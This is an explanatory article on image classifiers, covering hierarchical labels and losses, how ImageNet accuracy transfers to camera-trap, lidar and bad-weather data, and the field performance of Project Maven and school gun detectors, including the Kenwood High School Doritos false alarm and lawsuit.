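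Deng and colleagues used hand-designed image features, and their flat classifier was right on only 41.5% of photographs in the 1,000-category test. When they required 90% accuracy, their hedging classifier gave a specific category for 28% of photographs, a coarser one for 55% and "entity" for 17%. In a smaller test, they removed five categories, including "ambulance" and "German shepherd", from the training images and the tree. A flat classifier could never label those objects correctly, but the hedging classifier often gave a correct broader label.

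Better classifiers lose less detail when they give coarser answers. Goren and colleagues tested a similar method on more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. It first rescales the probabilities to correct for over- or underconfidence. It then starts at the likeliest specific label and moves up the label tree to broader ones until the summed probability of the specific labels under the current one reaches a threshold. For one large network, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4% while keeping 80% of the detail.

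"Detail" here depends only on how many categories a label rules out. By the same formula, "vulnerable road user" keeps 37% of the detail in a three-category list, although it gives a car most of the information it needs to choose caution. Engineers can correct for this by basing rewards on how useful each label is to the planner, since the 2012 method works with any non-negative rewards.

These methods also depend on accurate probabilities. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes a field-camera classifier that falls back to a broader insect group when its confidence is low. Across four levels of the tree, predictions with a stated probability of at least 0.9 were right between 85% and 92% of the time, so the model was overconfident at the worst level. A threshold chosen on daytime images could be similarly unreliable at night.

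A classifier that gives coarser answers for unfamiliar objects can also give them for familiar ones. *Arbor* (2026) presents a method that outputs a superclass, a coarser category containing several finer ones, when an image seems to show a category missing from training. In the superclasses with such a missing category, the method also gave the coarse label to 22% to 71% of images from known categories, which lowered its rate of exact answers there by 8 to 37 percentage points. A car that braked for every coarse label would brake for many familiar objects.

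Newer models that answer in free text can give general answers without a label tree, which makes them harder to score. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) grades each answer on a scale that runs from wrong, to correct but generic, to exact or more specific. It combines correctness and specificity in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low. A model whose answers were all correct but generic would score 1 for correctness and 0.5 for specificity, or 0.67 overall.

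### Penalising distant mistakes

Another approach keeps the specific labels but trains the classifier to make milder mistakes. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues at Five, a British self-driving company, took this approach in *Making Better Mistakes* (2019). They measured the severity of a mistake by how far up WordNet's tree the true and predicted labels meet, as the ImageNet challenge's abandoned "hierarchical error" had. Well-known ImageNet networks had made far fewer mistakes over the years, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe by this measure as before.

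The team proposed two changes to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the loss into one term for each step down the tree and gives the steps near the root more weight:

$$L=-\sum_{l=1}^{h} e^{-\alpha l}\,\ln P(C_l\mid C_{l-1})$$

Here $C_0$ is the root, $C_h$ is the true label, and the $C_l$ are the categories on the path between them. The number $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weights shrink. If $\alpha$ is 0, the terms add up to ordinary cross-entropy, so arranging a classifier as a tree does not by itself penalise distant mistakes more.

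Suppose the object at the kerb is a pedestrian. The original model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to pedestrian, 0.35 to cyclist and 0.25 to vehicle, while a second model assigns 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. With $\alpha=0.5$, hierarchical cross-entropy is 0.41 for the original model and 0.50 for the second, which assigns more probability to "vehicle".

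The team's other proposal, soft labels, changes the target instead. It moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the others, giving less to labels further away in the tree. At a typical setting, the target for a pedestrian in this small tree would be about 92% pedestrian, 7.5% cyclist and 0.6% vehicle.

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both losses on 608 ImageNet categories in a tree 13 levels high. They also tested a classifier built like WordTree.

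| Training method | Photographs labelled wrongly | Mean severity of a mistake | Mean severity over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| WordTree-style classifier | 34.2% | 6.94 | 2.38 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong setting | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

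The strong settings made the average mistake milder but caused so many extra mistakes that the total severity rose, as the last column shows. The soft labels did bring the five most likely labels closer to the correct one, reducing their mean distance from 5.63 to 5.19, which could help a planner that considers several possibilities. On photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset, a mild hierarchical loss reduced the mean severity of mistakes from 2.43 to 2.33 with almost no change in the error rate.

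More recent studies report that hierarchical models make milder mistakes without losing accuracy. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares a hierarchical and a flat model on 219 images of microscopic algae. Each model got the species wrong on 67 images, but the hierarchical model still got the genus right on 62 of those, against 45 for the flat model. In *H²EDL* (2026), a hierarchical model for aircraft types named the right manufacturer in 46.2% of its errors, against 38.9% for a flat model of about the same accuracy. These label hierarchies have an advantage because related species, and aircraft from the same manufacturer, tend to look alike.

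### Are hierarchical losses worth the trouble?

Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2019), in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, found that training with ordinary cross-entropy often reduced a hierarchical loss as well as training on that loss directly. In six experiments, the best version of their loss helped in one, made almost no difference in two and did worse on most measures in two. In the sixth, on articles about fish, it improved accuracy on broad categories but reduced it on fine ones. The benefits appeared only in tests with a single training example per category. They suspected that standard training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, gets stuck before it finds the shared structure within each branch.

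All six experiments classified text, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras, but image studies have found similar problems. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that a hierarchical loss had little effect when the whole network was trained at once. Training the network in nested stages, called a cascade, did reduce the severity of errors.

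The most extensive recent test had more favourable results. In *When Labels Have Structure*, Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) give the model an output for every category in the tree and add each category's probability to those of its ancestors. They also spread the training target up the tree, so a photograph of one bird species gives the model some training on the broader groups that include it. Across six networks and three datasets, this method beat ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 percentage points.

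The tree does not account for all of that gain. On a dataset of North American birds, the new loss raised one network's accuracy from 59.1% to 67.9%. Label smoothing, a standard technique that spreads a little of the target evenly over all labels without using the tree, raised it to 71.5%. Combining the two raised it to 73.2%. In the same comparison, another network trained with either of Bertinetto's losses reached at most 1% accuracy. The team used fixed settings, and tuning them might have prevented this. With an unchanged backbone from DINOv3's predecessor, the new loss scored 0.3 to 5.1 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy.

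Hierarchical losses can help, but they need careful tuning, and most of this evidence comes from classifying animals and aircraft. Driving researchers have also tried hierarchical training on 3D detectors. A developer who finds these losses too unreliable can still get a coarser answer from a trained flat classifier by adding up its probabilities for the labels within each broader category. The label tree is also useful for grading finished models, as Wu and colleagues recommended. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) offers such scores, with penalties that testers can adjust.

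### Word meanings and danger

A hierarchy built from word meanings does not necessarily group objects by danger. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a car classifying roadside objects, where mistaking a person for a tree is worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet classes people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts, so a loss based on WordNet would penalise mistaking a person for a tree less heavily than mistaking a lamppost for one.

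The coarser answer also depends on the tree. Suppose the tree separates road users on foot from those on wheels. For the object at the kerb, "on wheels" has a probability of 0.60 and "pedestrian" has 0.40. With a threshold of 0.70, only "road user" qualifies. With a threshold of 0.50, WordTree's method of descending from the root would return "on wheels", which rules out the most likely single label, "pedestrian". The method used by Goren's team, which climbs up from "pedestrian", would return "road user".

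Engineers can group labels in a tree by danger, and a classifier that adds up its probabilities after training can use that tree immediately. Training a network on the tree may be harder. When Bertinetto's team randomly shuffled the categories in their trees, their loss functions became much worse at keeping mistakes close to the truth. They concluded that a network can probably learn a tree well only if the tree reflects how things look. A danger-based tree would be far less arbitrary than a shuffled one, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance would suffer.

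A car may also need several groupings at once. A cyclist belongs with pedestrians for judging the risk of injury, but with vehicles for predicting movement along a lane. A single tree allows each category only one parent, so WordTree kept only one of the dog's two. Adding up probabilities allows both groupings, since the same three numbers give 0.75 for "vulnerable road user" and 0.60 for "on wheels". The 2012 hedging method adds probabilities this way, so it can use WordNet's full graph. Deng and colleagues excluded methods that multiply probabilities down a tree from their larger tests, because a category with several paths from the root could end up with inconsistent probabilities. Chan and colleagues describe how to extend their loss to categories with several parents by dividing the target among the parents, but they tested it only on trees.

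Coarser labels also do not account for the direction of a mistake. Suppose the probabilities at the kerb are 0.75 for vehicle, 0.15 for pedestrian and 0.10 for cyclist. The software accepts "vehicle" because it passes the 70% threshold, despite a one-in-four chance that the object is a vulnerable road user. The same threshold led to caution in the original example, but here it hides the danger. Measuring distance in the tree does not help, because the distance between two labels is the same in both directions.

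Mori and colleagues built their own tree from traffic law, and they doubt that hierarchical losses are necessary for driving. They count nearly all confusions between their legal categories as critical, because most would make a car break a rule. They found only two cases in which a broader category was an acceptable conservative estimate.

A table of penalties, like the one in the earlier braking example, handles the direction of an error better, because it can assign different penalties to mistaking a child for a dog and mistaking a dog for a child. With the penalties in that example, the car would brake for the probable vehicle at the kerb. The classifier can keep its flat list of labels, provided that the list separates people from vehicles and the software passes on the probability of every label.

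## Do ImageNet gains carry over to cameras in the field?

Engineers choosing a pretrained network for a camera often compare candidates by ImageNet accuracy. This works only if the networks that do best on ImageNet also do best on the camera's images. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that retrain many ImageNet networks for practical tasks. These experiments test how useful the trained weights are and how well ImageNet accuracy predicts this, but they don't test ImageNet's categories. Field tests in new places and weather are harder to interpret, and in some of them it is also unclear whether the list of labels fits.

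### Nineteen networks on six practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, compared 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%. They fine-tuned each network, meaning they continued training it on images from each new task, and tried many training settings to get its best result. An earlier study led by Kornblith had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did consistently better on 12 other datasets, but all 12 came from the web, often through keyword searches like those used to build ImageNet. The new study used six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose.

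The table shows three of the networks. Each task has its own measure, scaled so that 100 is perfect. The last column gives the points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet, which is the slope of a line fitted to the networks that score above 70% on ImageNet.

| Task | AlexNet, 2012 (ImageNet 56.5%) | VGG-16, 2014 (73.4%) | EfficientNet B4, 2019 (83.4%) | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
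| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 63.6 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 92.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

The early gains carried over. VGG-16 beat AlexNet on all six tasks, by 1 to 29 points. EfficientNet B4 scored ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet but did slightly worse on four of the six tasks.

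Even the modest slope for camera traps depends on one network, ConvNeXt-tiny from 2022, which scored 78.5, well ahead of the others. Without it, a line through the published scores has a slope of about −0.03. The protein task has a steeper slope, but its best network was DenseNet-121, which gets only 74.4% on ImageNet. The winner of the public competition on the protein images also used DenseNet-121.

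Scores can also stop rising because a task is nearly solved. That probably happened with the satellite images, where most networks exceeded 99%. The retina scans still left room for improvement, since the competition's winning team reached 92.7 on a hidden test with a single older network by adding training data and changing how they trained it. Fang's team raised their scores on that test by at least 3 points when they used larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data. Even then, ResNet-152, which is deeper and does better on ImageNet, scored 89.0, no better than ResNet-50 at 89.6.

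Fang and colleagues think the source of the pictures explains the difference from the earlier study. They ruled out the small number of categories as the cause by repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of web photographs in ten categories, where results followed ImageNet accuracy closely. They also found that, for every task except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its score on a given one, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. Someone choosing a network for a camera would probably gain more from testing candidates on a few thousand of that camera's pictures than from choosing one that scores five points higher on ImageNet.

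### Newer models

The best replication with newer models comes from ecology. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 vision transformers, the type of network behind most current image models, including self-supervised models and models trained on captioned web images. The nine tasks covered subjects ranging from plankton to beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. The correlation between rankings by ImageNet accuracy and by average score was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It fell to 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so ImageNet accuracy may rank the best models as well as it ranks the rest.

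Two models with the same ImageNet score can differ widely on wildlife. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and Apple's AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet. On iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, DINOv2 scores 30.5 and AIMv2 scores 20.5, on a 0 to 100 measure that gives every species equal weight. Stevens trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged backbones. Full fine-tuning would raise all the scores and might narrow the gap between the two models.

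Pretraining data may be a better guide than the ImageNet score. Fang's team also fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images. When a CLIP model and an ImageNet model had the same architecture, the CLIP model did better on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but not clearly better on the other three tasks. Their largest CLIP model reached 83.4% on the camera traps, so higher accuracy was possible than ConvNeXt-tiny's 78.5%.

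### Tests that keep ImageNet's labels and change the pictures

Researchers have built several tests that keep ImageNet's categories but replace its photographs. ImageNetV2 follows the original collection process as closely as possible. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other likenesses. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in unexpected rooms. The model isn't retrained and the list of labels stays the same, so a lower score should reflect the changed pictures, provided the test's own labels are right.

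Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs, estimate that many labels in the newer tests are wrong. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, and looked only at photographs on which both gave the same answer. That shared answer was rarely wrong on the relabelled ImageNet photographs. On the newer tests, it contradicted the official label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often, and the team attributed the excess to wrong labels.

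| Test | Photographs | Shared answer contradicts the test's label | Shared answer wrong on relabelled ImageNet, same categories | Estimated wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 |
| ObjectNet (shared categories) | 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 |

The estimate assumes that the two models make shared mistakes as rarely on the new pictures as on the old ones. This is plausible for ImageNetV2, which was built using ImageNet's methods and so should have similar errors. It is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because photographs chosen for being deceptive may well mislead both models in the same way. Some of the 433 supposed label errors in ImageNet-A are therefore probably mistakes by the models.

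In the same counts, both models gave the official label on about 60% of ImageNetV2, 40% of ImageNet-A, 72% of ImageNet-R and 58% of ObjectNet. These figures are minimums for each model's own score, which is probably much higher, because the counts exclude any photograph that either model labelled differently. Even 40% is a large advance on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 started near zero by design. As scores approach 100%, wrong labels in a few percent of the photographs will account for much of the remaining error, and small differences between the best models will mean little.

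### Wildlife cameras at new sites

A camera trap is a motion-triggered camera fixed to a tree or post. Like a security camera, it photographs the same background thousands of times, so a classifier can learn to recognise the clearing instead of the deer. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that tests on new pictures from the training locations substantially overstate accuracy at new locations. Fang's team drew its camera-trap photographs from those researchers' dataset and used only the half of the test set taken at the training locations. The team's scores therefore measure accuracy at those locations, and the network that scores highest there might not do so at a new one.

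iWildCam became a standard test of this problem through WILDS, a 2021 benchmark that trains a model on some cameras and tests it on others. Results from individual projects vary. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on photographs from the United States whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian photographs of the same species. The labels still fitted, so the loss must come from changes in the pictures or in how often each species appeared.

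The same paper cites a project in Gabon whose model correctly classified 90% of 23,868 photographs from 227 camera stations absent from training. The test included some species that were also absent from training. Errors on those species may come from a missing label, while errors on familiar species come from changed appearance. A single accuracy figure combines the two, so separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar species would be more useful.

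Cleaner labels do not seem to solve the location problem. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes models trained on Tanzanian photographs whose labels required different levels of agreement among human labellers. After fine-tuning on photographs from a Kenyan project, all the models did about equally well there.

A more promising remedy is to run a detector first, crop the picture to the animal and give the classifier only the crop. This removes most of the background the classifier might rely on, but also context that can help. When Volkov's team cropped ImageNet photographs to their largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%, and SigLIP 2's from 89.0% to 82.2%. A classifier that will be used on crops should therefore also be trained on them.

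A fixed camera's pictures also change with the seasons and the animals passing through. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) simulates a long deployment by updating a model on all the labelled pictures a camera has collected so far, then testing it on the next period. The team started from BioCLIP 2, a model trained to recognise species, and tested it on pictures from 20 cameras. Ordinary fine-tuning, the most common way to adapt a model, did not reliably prepare it for the future pictures. A security company that tunes a detector to a car park in summer could face the same difficulty by winter, even though the labels stay the same.

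### German cars and American cars

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a detector on each of five driving datasets and tested it on all five. The detector used only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so ImageNet's weights played no part. The experiment tests the use of a fixed label, "car", together with detection research's average precision score.

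The largest drop occurred between KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and Waymo's dataset, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On fully visible cars within 30 metres in Waymo's test, a detector scored 85.3 when trained on Waymo's data and 11.9 when trained on KITTI.

The German-trained detector was finding most of the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size. The test accepts a box only if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total volume the two boxes cover, exceeds 0.7. Imagine a true box 4.8 metres long, 2.0 wide and 1.7 high, and a predicted box of 4.0 by 1.7 by 1.5 metres that lies entirely inside it:

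$$\frac{4.0\times1.7\times1.5}{4.8\times2.0\times1.7}=\frac{10.2}{16.3}\approx0.63$$

The box fails, so it counts as a false detection and the car counts as missed. Viewed from above, which ignores height, the same box has a ratio of 0.71 and passes. This helps explain why the German-trained detector scored 45.2 on the bird's-eye version of the test. On a road, the software would detect the vehicle but might place its far end 80 centimetres too close.

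Wang's team tried several corrections, which show how much of the loss came from size:

| Detector trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 |
| Add the average difference in car size to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Retrain on German scans with the cars enlarged to the American average | 53.3 |
| Retrain on ten labelled American scenes | 70.9 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 |
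| Detector trained on Waymo instead | 85.3 |

Using the true sizes closed almost nine-tenths of the gap. A developer would not have those sizes, but using only ten labelled scenes closed about 80% of the gap. Adding the average size difference to each box worked badly because the detector had already enlarged its boxes a little for the larger cars, so the correction made them too large.

Most of this difference in size is probably a change in appearance under a label that still fits. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup more than five metres long, while Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf. But the datasets use different lists of labels, from 4 types of object in Waymo to 23 in nuScenes, and a pickup or van that one dataset counts as a car may have another label elsewhere. Wang and colleagues converted all five datasets to KITTI's format, but the conversion could not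 restore distinctions that the original annotators never recorded. Some of the difference in size may therefore come from different definitions of "car", and we cannot tell how much by comparing average sizes.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

Bad weather changes how objects look but not what they are, so a drop in accuracy in bad weather should be easier to interpret than one after a change of country. ACDC, a 2021 dataset of street scenes, has 4,006 images divided evenly among fog, night, rain and snow. Each is paired with an image of about the same place in normal conditions. ACDC uses the same 19 categories as Cityscapes, an older dataset of city streets in good weather. If a model trained on Cityscapes does worse on a foggy ACDC image than on its clear partner, the cause is the scene's appearance, because the street and the labels are the same.

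ACDC also marks the parts of each image that annotators could not identify from the bad-weather picture alone, so a model's failures there can be separated from its failures on objects that people can still recognise. More rainy training images may teach a model to recognise a cyclist whom a person can still make out in the rain. If fog hides the cyclist completely, neither more images nor a better list of labels will help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

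Wang's results suggest that weather and darkness affect lidar detectors less than location and car size. Lyft's dataset contains only clear days in Palo Alto, yet the detector trained on it scored 64.7 on Waymo's test, which includes rain and night. This was the highest score of any detector not trained on Waymo's data. The detector trained on nuScenes, which includes rain and night, scored 36.7. This is weak evidence, since nuScenes used a sparser laser scanner and was recorded partly in Singapore. It also doesn't extend to cameras, because lidar provides its own light.

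### Project Maven

Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in surveillance footage, began in April 2017 with a fixed list of object classes. Its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, said that year the immediate focus was 38 classes, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Maven is therefore evidence about flat lists of labels, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of its models started from ImageNet weights, because the military keeps them secret.

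Project Maven's first models struggled on drone video in Somalia. Like an ImageNet classifier, they treated each frame as a separate picture, and they could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson explains that their bounding boxes flickered and marked so many things that analysts stopped using the software. Analysts later found it useful at times, and in one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom everyone watching had missed. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

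An official says in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) that an algorithm made for one region would not be perfect in another, and that the military would need different versions. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives the example of models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. The label "person" means the same thing in both countries, so the drop came from changed appearance.

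The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven overall and 30% for Maven in snow. The figures cover several kinds of imagery, not drone video alone. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats the overall comparison and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. Success rates also depend on the confidence threshold. The official quoted by C4ISRNET said some operators might want to see only detections with at least 80% confidence, while others might accept 20% to catch what people miss. The lower threshold would find more tanks but raise more false alarms, so success rates at different thresholds are not comparable.

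In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The military collected more satellite images and had its contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of tanks approaching Kyiv. Snow is a change in appearance, but the problem with tanks could have been the labels or the training images. A list drawn up for fighting Islamic State may have had no "tank" label, or it may have had the label but too few pictures of tanks in a Ukrainian winter. Retraining can fix either problem, so we can't tell from the later improvement which one it was.

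Maven has since spread to every US combatant command, and the military has used it in the 2026 war against Iran. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now describes the program's computer vision as state of the art. But changes in appearance still cause trouble. Manson told Hendrix that in trials of models trained to recognise Chinese warships from small drone boats, spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

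*Point, click, destroy* reports that the models in Ukraine also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. If the aim is to count every tank, the problem is the tanks' changed appearance, and training on pictures of damaged tanks would help. But a model that called every wreck a "tank" would still mislead users looking for targets, because its labels would not distinguish working tanks from destroyed ones. A human reviewer can tell them apart, but only with enough time to look. Kraus reports that one officer described a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." when approving the software's conclusions.

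## Gun detectors on school cameras

In many American schools, software searches security-camera footage for guns, and human reviewers check what it flags, much as analysts check Project Maven's detections. The best-known suppliers are Omnilert, based in Virginia, and ZeroEyes, based near Philadelphia. Their products are a test of using a fixed list of labels, here little more than "gun", and of counting all mistakes equally, two practices that later systems took from ImageNet. They can't be used to judge ImageNet-trained weights, because no public source shows whether either company's models started from them.

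### From camera to alert

Both systems use the cameras a school already has. Omnilert says its software finds a person, then searches the area around the body for a handgun or long gun. It follows the object across several frames and checks whether its position and movement fit a gun in someone's hand. In *Omnilert Gun Detect*, Green (2024), the company's director of artificial intelligence, recommends this tracking to reduce false alarms and tells developers not to rely on a network's raw confidence scores.

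According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images if the estimated likelihood of a threat passes a set threshold. If they approve the alert, school staff receive pictures and video and decide whether to involve the police. At ZeroEyes, company reviewers, mostly military veterans and former police officers, make that decision. When one of them clicks "dispatch", the company contacts the nearest 911 centre and phones the customer. Tim Sulzer, ZeroEyes' co-founder and technology chief, described the process to the podcast host Ian Krietzberg.

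Sulzer also said that the company trained its first model on pictures from the web and tested it on clips from *The Matrix*, and that its performance on a real security camera was "terrible". The company's patent application, *Intelligent Video Surveillance System and Method* (Sulzer, Lahiff and Day, 2020), lists ImageNet among the datasets whose pictures are unlike the footage a detector will process. Online pictures of guns often show them close up and in profile, while a typical security camera points down from a height of 10 to 12 feet. Wildlife cameras and Maven had the same kind of distribution shift. ZeroEyes responded by filming its own guns on security cameras. Schools would not let staff carry guns through corridors full of students, so the company filmed them in front of green screens and added the customers' buildings as the background. Omnilert trains only on real camera footage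 and argues that green screens introduce false shadows and halos.

ZeroEyes first used Faster R-CNN, an accurate but slow detector, and later off-the-shelf YOLO models from the company Ultralytics. Developers usually started Faster R-CNN from an ImageNet-trained backbone, whereas Ultralytics supplies weights trained on COCO. The early models are therefore more likely than the later ones to have used ImageNet weights, but this is a guess based on common practice.

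### One label and everything else

Sulzer summed up the software's output as "gun or no gun". A ZeroEyes handout for Iowa legislators likewise describes a firearm as the only object ZeroEyes looks for. A detector with one label can turn its score $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Applying a sigmoid to the "gun" score gives the same probability as softmax over two labels, "gun" and "everything else", with the second score fixed at zero. A "gun" score of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90.

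Adding a label for a harmless object helps only when the picture has enough detail to recognise the object. Suppose engineers add a third label, "food packet", and the other two scores stay the same. If a crisp packet is clearly visible and scores 3.0 for the new label, the probability of "gun" falls to 0.30. If the packet is crumpled and half hidden by a hand, and scores only 0.5, the probability of "gun" is still 0.77.

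Omnilert's software recognises "dozens of benign objects", including phones and hand tools, so its internal list contains more than "gun", but its alerts concern only guns. The ZeroEyes patent application describes a label tree that subdivides only guns. It splits "gun" into "pistol" and "rifle", then splits each by its position or by the direction it points, as on a clock face.

No list of harmless objects can be complete. ZeroEyes could film pistols and rifles systematically, varying the distance, light and angle, but "not a gun" covers anything a student might carry, held in any way. Developers must therefore choose examples, often from past mistakes. The patent application describes saving false detections and adding them to later training, and Green advises giving as much attention to "training-out" harmless objects as to training in guns. This should help most with objects similar to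 those already mistaken for guns.

Test scores can hide the difficulty. The patent application gives a pass mark for new models, based on their true detections (TP) and false ones (FP) in test videos:

$$\frac{FP/TP}{TP/FP}=\left(\frac{FP}{TP}\right)^2<0.01$$

One model made 52 true detections and 4 false ones, which gives 0.0059, so it passed. The rule in effect requires more than ten true detections for every false one. But that ratio depends on how much of the test footage shows guns. In a school where guns almost never appear, nearly all of this model's detections would be false.

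### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old student Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had eaten a packet of Doritos after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. Omnilert flagged an image of him. The company's monitoring team judged that the image closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it to the school district.

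According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter, because only the central safety office decides whether to notify the police. Principals receive alerts and cancellations for information.

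But at 7:17, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned there. School officials said the principal did not know about the cancellation. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen said that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him; they found the crisp packet.

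### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Inspector General for Education published a report on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket. They rejected the idea that the software had simply mistaken a blue crisp packet for a gun. The camera may have recorded him putting the packet away. Matthews writes that the investigators also mentioned the object's reflective surface. Omnilert uses the relation between hand and object to rule out false detections, but here that relation apparently made the software more likely to detect a gun.

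The investigators also explained how the principal could have missed the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. A user who zoomed in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm it because the district supplied no attendance records. The investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year.

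The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputed the finding. The Inspector General's reason describes what the software was designed to detect but does not show that its errors affect everyone equally. Even without a label for race, skin tone could affect detection by changing the contrast between a hand and an object. The ZeroEyes patent application lists the skin tone of a shooter's hand among the things training videos should vary. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would be a stronger test of bias. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which testing the software cannot determine.

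### The students' lawsuit

Allen and three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

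According to the complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the alert had a 90% confidence rating. The three people who cancelled it had recognised the object as a packet of crisps. More than ten minutes later, the principal allegedly took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Eight officers then arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys, according to the complaint as described in Simpson's (2026) *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one.

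According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes reporting by Ars Technica, the principal's message said that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, people had dropped that doubt by the time officers were responding to a person "with a weapon". Software similarly discards uncertainty when it passes on only the most likely label.

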